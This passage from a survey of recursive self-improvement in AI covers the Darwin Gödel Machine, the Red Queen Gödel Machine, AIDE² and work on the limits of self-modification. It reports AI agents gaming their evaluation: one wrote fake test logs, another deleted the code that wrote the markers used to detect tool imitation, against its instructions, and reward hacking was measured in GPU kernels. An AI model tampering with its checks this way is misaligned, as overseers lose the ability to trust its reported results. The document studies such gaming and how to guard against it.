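*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the quality of the evaluator limits how far any process of self-improvement can go. If so, a system that could improve its own evaluator might get further, and keeping the evaluator out of its reach would rule that out. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* with a system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. It extends work such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents edit their own code under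 a fixed test.

The system keeps a collection of workspaces. Each one holds the code for agents that do a task, the code for evaluators that grade them, and a meta-agent that edits both. The underlying language model does not change. The search is divided into periods, and a single frozen version of the evaluator grades all the work in each one. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete to replace it. A challenger must outperform the current evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor. For evaluators of research papers, the anchor consists of past decisions to accept or reject papers, and for evaluators of proofs, it consists of grades from human markers. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so it never compares scores based on different standards. The agents cannot edit the software that runs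 this procedure.

A mining robot could follow the same rule. It may design new scales, but it may install one only if it weighs a set of standard weights more accurately than the old scale. A scale that always read 500 would fail at once. Likewise, an evaluator that approved everything would be right about only half the examples in an anchor with equal numbers of good and bad ones. This directly challenges premise 2, which assumes that a system able to install a better sensor could just as well install a false one.

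Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar one whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figures are the percentage of held-out tasks that each solved, and "effort" is how much reasoning the model did:

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra alone | With fixed evaluators | With evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
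| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

The search did not use the held-out tasks, so these gains are unlikely to be an illusion of the kind Zhou found. They are smaller at high effort, where the evolved agent beat the plain model by less than 3 points. On Polyglot, a set of programming problems that is easier to search on, the system scored 71.7 percent, compared with 69.9 percent, and used fewer computing resources.

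Real tests scored the programming agents throughout, and the agents could not change those scores. The evolving evaluator, a code reviewer, added a second opinion. The programming results therefore show that a system can gain from influencing part of its feedback when there is another part it cannot change.

Paper writing is a harder test because no benchmark can score a new paper directly. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 39 percent of the evolving system's papers and 22 percent of the fixed system's, with both systems using similar resources for search. But the panel contained no people, and one reviewer had evolved within the system. If the reviewers tended to accept the same kind of bad paper, the writers could have learned to produce it. The strictest reviewer accepted 2 percent of the evolving system's papers and 1 percent of the fixed system's.

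The results for mathematical proofs depend noticeably on which graders are used. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of 4.07 for a system that people had designed for Olympiad problems. When the evolved grader's marks were excluded, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08, but the evolved prover still beat its counterpart with fixed evaluators, which scored 3.60.

An anchor has limits even when nobody can tamper with it. Chen and colleagues point out that it makes successive *evaluators* comparable, but not the work they grade. A reviewer might judge a fixed set of human papers well and still misjudge the unfamiliar papers that an AI writes to get a high score from it. Iacob and colleagues found this kind of bias in a reviewer from the fixed system, which accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human ones. They corrected it by rewarding new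 reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This made the reviewer about equally strict with both kinds of paper, but somewhat less accurate on the anchor.

The experiment also does not show whether the system became better at improving itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that the meta-agent could change in both of the systems that Iacob and colleagues compared, so the comparison cannot show what effect changing it had.

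Of 90 studies that Chen and colleagues classified as claiming recursive self-improvement, 14 let the system alter its evaluator, marking criteria or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference for checking the changes. An AI assistant did much of the classifying, and human readers checked only part of it. Without a fixed outside reference, a rising score could mean that the system got better or that the test got easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two by having the old and new evaluators grade the same frozen set of candidates and comparing both sets of grades with results that the system cannot alter.

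## How far systems have improved under scores they do not control

Keeping a score out of a system's reach prevents false progress, but the system may still fail to improve. Zhou's model barely improved under a judge that could not mistake a wrong answer for a right one. AlphaZero did reach superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, under rules that it could not change and that decided the winner. But a board game is a closed domain, where the rules determine every outcome and nothing beyond the board matters.

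Programs that rewrite their own software to do practical work are more like the mining robot. Two of them show fairly clearly how much such a system can improve when it cannot control most of its score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small Python program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then goes through the following loop 80 times:

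1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
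5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agents could rewrite their prompts, their tools and the order of their steps. They could not change the language model's weights, the procedure that picked parents and maintained the archive, or the tests that came with the tasks.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. The first agent solved 20 percent of them and the best later one solved 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the useful changes were mundane, such as a tool that replaced one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole thing, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

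The gain on SWE-bench is too large to be luck. If none of the 80 new agents had been any better than the first, each would have scored 20 percent on 200 tasks, give or take about 3 points, and the best would have reached about 27 percent by chance. The agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's share, although it had never trained on them. Transfer was weaker for the agent from the Polyglot run, which solved 24.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with the first agent's 20 percent. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first agent and the one from the SWE-bench run on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they solved 19 percent and 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, respectively.

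Keeping the weaker agents helped. In the SWE-bench run, two agents that scored worse than their parents became ancestors of the eventual best agent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made later improvements harder to find. In another comparison, the original agent made all the modifications without being improved itself, and the gains came early and then tapered off. This suggests that agents in the full system were getting better at improving agents, which would be strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

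The evolved agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best commercial agents. A run took two weeks and, according to The Decoder, cost around $22,000.

### The agent that removed its markers

The language model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as ordinary text without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by one of the organisations behind the project, describes an agent that produced a fake log of its code passing a series of tests. The log became part of the model's input, so the agent went on as if the tests had been run. The agent had falsified its own inputs, so they no longer showed whether its code worked.

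Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the system could correct this behavior itself. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's program wrote markers into the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had been imitating a tool. Each agent received a score from 0 to 2, where 2 meant it never imitated a tool and always used real ones.

After 150 rounds, one line of agents had reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. Another had reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers used by the check, despite being instructed to leave them alone. The check therefore found no markers, even though the model could still imitate tools.

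This was input tampering. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents during self-modification, and the agents gamed the check more often when it was not hidden. But the check read a log that the agent's own code produced. This was like locking away the program that computes the mining robot's reward but leaving the scale unprotected. In the main runs, the score depended on whether the finished software passed the benchmark's tests, so an agent could not raise it by changing its log.

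### A research agent that rewrites research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, published by the company Weco AI in September 2026, describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on a research task, such as training a model to make better predictions, by repeatedly editing code to raise a score it can see. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system grades on data the agent has never seen. In the outer loop, a second agent reads these private grades and rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if its average grade beats the best so far.

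The outer agent could change how the inner agent searched for solutions, what it remembered and how it prompted its language model. The language models, the budget for each task, the private grading, the rule for accepting rewrites and the human-designed outer agent all stayed fixed. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer agent edited next, but the rewritten inner agent did not take over the editing. The main run was therefore closer to what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement.

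In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. That number proves little by itself. By Chen and colleagues' calculation, a process that tests 99 worthless proposals will accept about four of them on average. The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Agent designed by people |
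|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contest puzzles (contest performance) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine learning competitions (average percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: machine learning research code (percent improvement) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2: a weather model (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The agent designed by people took two years of work, so matching it in eight days is impressive. The two are effectively tied on FML-Bench, and the weather result comes from three runs on a single task. Most of the progress also came early. Halfway through the run, the leading agent already scored 0.730 on MLE-Bench, 19.7 on FML-Bench and 0.798 on WeatherBench 2, so the second half produced a clear gain only on the contest puzzles.

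About a quarter of the rewrites that the system rejected after private grading had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores. A system that selected on visible scores would have accepted them.

The agents also became less likely to game their scores, although nobody had selected for this. In the test, an agent tried to make kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, fast in isolation. The researchers then put each kernel into the training program of a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed, or lost more than half of its speedup, inside the training program. Across 38 cases, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 39 percent halfway through the run and 32 percent at the end. For the agent designed by people, the rate was 39 percent.

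That is a drop from about 21 cases to 12, which is encouraging but not conclusive with so few cases. As with *SpecBench*, the measure also cannot distinguish gaming from honest failure. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that a hidden test would score its solutions and that it should prefer approaches that generalise, which might explain part of the drop.

The score was almost, but not entirely, separate from the agent. One task's scoring script failed every test case whenever a single case crashed, and one of the accepted rewrites included a patch that prevented this. The patch made the score more accurate, but a rewrite that can repair a scoring script may also be able to corrupt one, which gives premise 2 some support. The private grades would be safer if the agent's code had no effect on how the script ran.

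The researchers also tested whether the agent had become better at improving agents. They gave the outer agent's job to the version that led halfway through the run and compared it with the agent designed by people. Both started from a copy of that leading version. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the one designed by people. The evolved agent seemed to reach its final level sooner, but the runs varied too much to tell whether it was better at improving agents.

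### What the evidence for self-improvement consists of

That last test is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, but few studies include it. Chen and colleagues distinguish claims about the product (for example, that the final system is better than the first) from claims about the process (for example, that the system has become better at improving systems). They checked their 90 studies for evidence supporting each kind of claim.

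The evidence about the final systems is reasonably good. In 54 of the 90 studies (60 percent), researchers tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it. That share may be too high, because it was only 45 percent in a sample that people had checked carefully. There is less evidence about the improvement process. Only 20 studies ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results independently, so most of the others could be reporting one lucky run.

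Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. Chen and colleagues illustrate why the starting point matters. Suppose two systems both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the earlier improver works on the first system and the later one works on the second, the later improver will look eight times as good, even if the two improvers are identical.

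The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with an unchanging modifier does not rule this out, because the modifiers in the two runs were soon working on different agents. The comparison shows that letting the modifier change helped over the whole run, but not that a later modifier would beat an earlier one on the same agent.

A few of the stricter comparisons did find an improvement. In a test of the MetaRSI system, the original improver raised the score of one copy of a released system by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised another copy's score by 7.2 points. In a test of the STOP system, the improved improver was better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Some systems have therefore become better at improving systems without having control over their scores, but the comparisons covered too few steps to show whether the advantage would keep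 growing.

An external test can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. In a robotics experiment described by Chen and colleagues, the system accepted a new skill only after the skill passed several tests, including one on a task the system had not practised. In 123 rounds, it never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn. The test for reaching an object used a sphere around the target, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

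### What the laboratories report

The companies that build the largest models have more computing power and staff than these research projects, but outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' own reports. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the systems it was measuring had some influence over the measurement.

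Even if the figure is accurate, it measures Claude's share of the work, not the rate of progress. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The gain would be larger if Claude also sped up the work that people led, and smaller if people had to spend time checking what it did.

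Faster research is self-sustaining only if each gain leads to another at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this with elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Whether the gains sustain themselves depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

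Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI raises research output by 5 percent, and this output improves AI by another 4 percent. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The next round adds 1.6 percent, the one after that adds 0.64 percent, and the total improvement, including the first 10 percent, levels off at about 17 percent. If the product were 1.2, each round would be larger than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

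None of this depends on whether an AI can alter its inputs. A laboratory's loop product could be below 1 because experiments need scarce chips or because people have to review the results. Giving the AI write access to its own scores would not remove either limit.

### Where a fixed score stops helping

A fixed test is useful only while better systems score higher on it than worse ones. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-modifying coding agent that Chen and colleagues discuss, raised its accuracy from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the 60 tasks that guided its changes. That left only about four tasks unsolved, so no further improvement could have raised its score by more than 7 points. It gained only 10 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not used.

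An agent in this position needs harder tasks, not control over its score. If it changed its 93 percent to 100, it still would not know which of two new versions was better. People can supply harder tasks, and an AI can help write them if something outside its control checks that the new test is sound, as in the system whose evaluators evolve. A fixed scoring rule can also have no ceiling. For example, a program that plays a game against its own latest version always has an opponent of about its own strength, even though the rules never change.

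Scores can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models speed up programs that decide whether a user may do something. Some of the faster programs reused an earlier decision instead of checking again, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw permission without the program detecting it. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old high score, although a correct program was in the archive every time.

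When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rules, the system chose a program that passed those safety tests in all 48 runs, though three of the chosen programs failed a separate set of tests. An evaluator that nobody may alter can therefore cause problems if the world changes. But the remedy was to retest the programs, and a system can request new tests without being able to falsify the results.

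Time is a harder limit to overcome. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested 80 new agents in two weeks, or about one every four hours, because computers can run programming tests quickly. If the mining robot had to spend a month underground to test each new version of its drill, 80 tests in a row would take almost seven years. Faster processors would help it design the drill but would not shorten the tests. Its owners could build 80 robots and test 80 drills at once, but then no drill could benefit from the results of the others.

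### Whether data limits what self-modification can gain

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general argument that a machine cannot get very far by rewriting itself. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

If the machine does the improving, *O* rises with its intelligence *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. But the easiest improvements may come first, so *R* may rise as well. If *O* and *R* both grow in proportion to *I*, they cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year, without an explosion.

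To find out how *R* behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. In his model, the machine starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and updates these probabilities as data come in. It could improve its predictions in four ways:

- **Accuracy:** It could carry out the calculation more exactly, but no better than perfectly.
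- **Speed:** It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior:** It could start from better assumptions, but without evidence it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- **Data:** It could collect more informative data, which has no fixed limit but requires contact with the world.

The machine therefore eventually stops gaining from rewriting its own software and has to look for better hardware and data. How hard these are to get depends on its surroundings. Benthall acknowledges that this does not decisively rule out an intelligence explosion.

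The argument's main weakness is that it shows limits exist without showing where they are. Practical prediction methods often only approximate the ideal calculation, as Benthall notes, so a machine might improve a great deal before reaching that ideal. To be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, a machine must greatly exceed people, who are also limited by their data and hardware, but it does not have to predict perfectly. The argument is also weaker in a closed domain such as chess, where a program that knows the rules can generate as many games as it has time to play.

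For the mining robot, though, Benthall is probably right that contact with the world matters. By rewriting itself, the robot could become a better geologist, learn more from each hole and choose the next one more wisely, but it still couldn't know where the ore is if nobody had drilled there.

This limit applies to any learner, even one with complete control over its senses, because a robot could not learn about the rock from readings it wrote itself. Such readings might even make its predictions worse, as Benthall points out that a perfectly correct update on biased data can do. A learner needs the freedom to choose what to observe, but it can learn without the power to falsify its readings.

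The restriction hinders the robot's progress if designers have to keep the robot out of the mine to protect its scale. The robot would then have to learn from old surveys and simulations, and it might stop improving once it had learned all it could from them.
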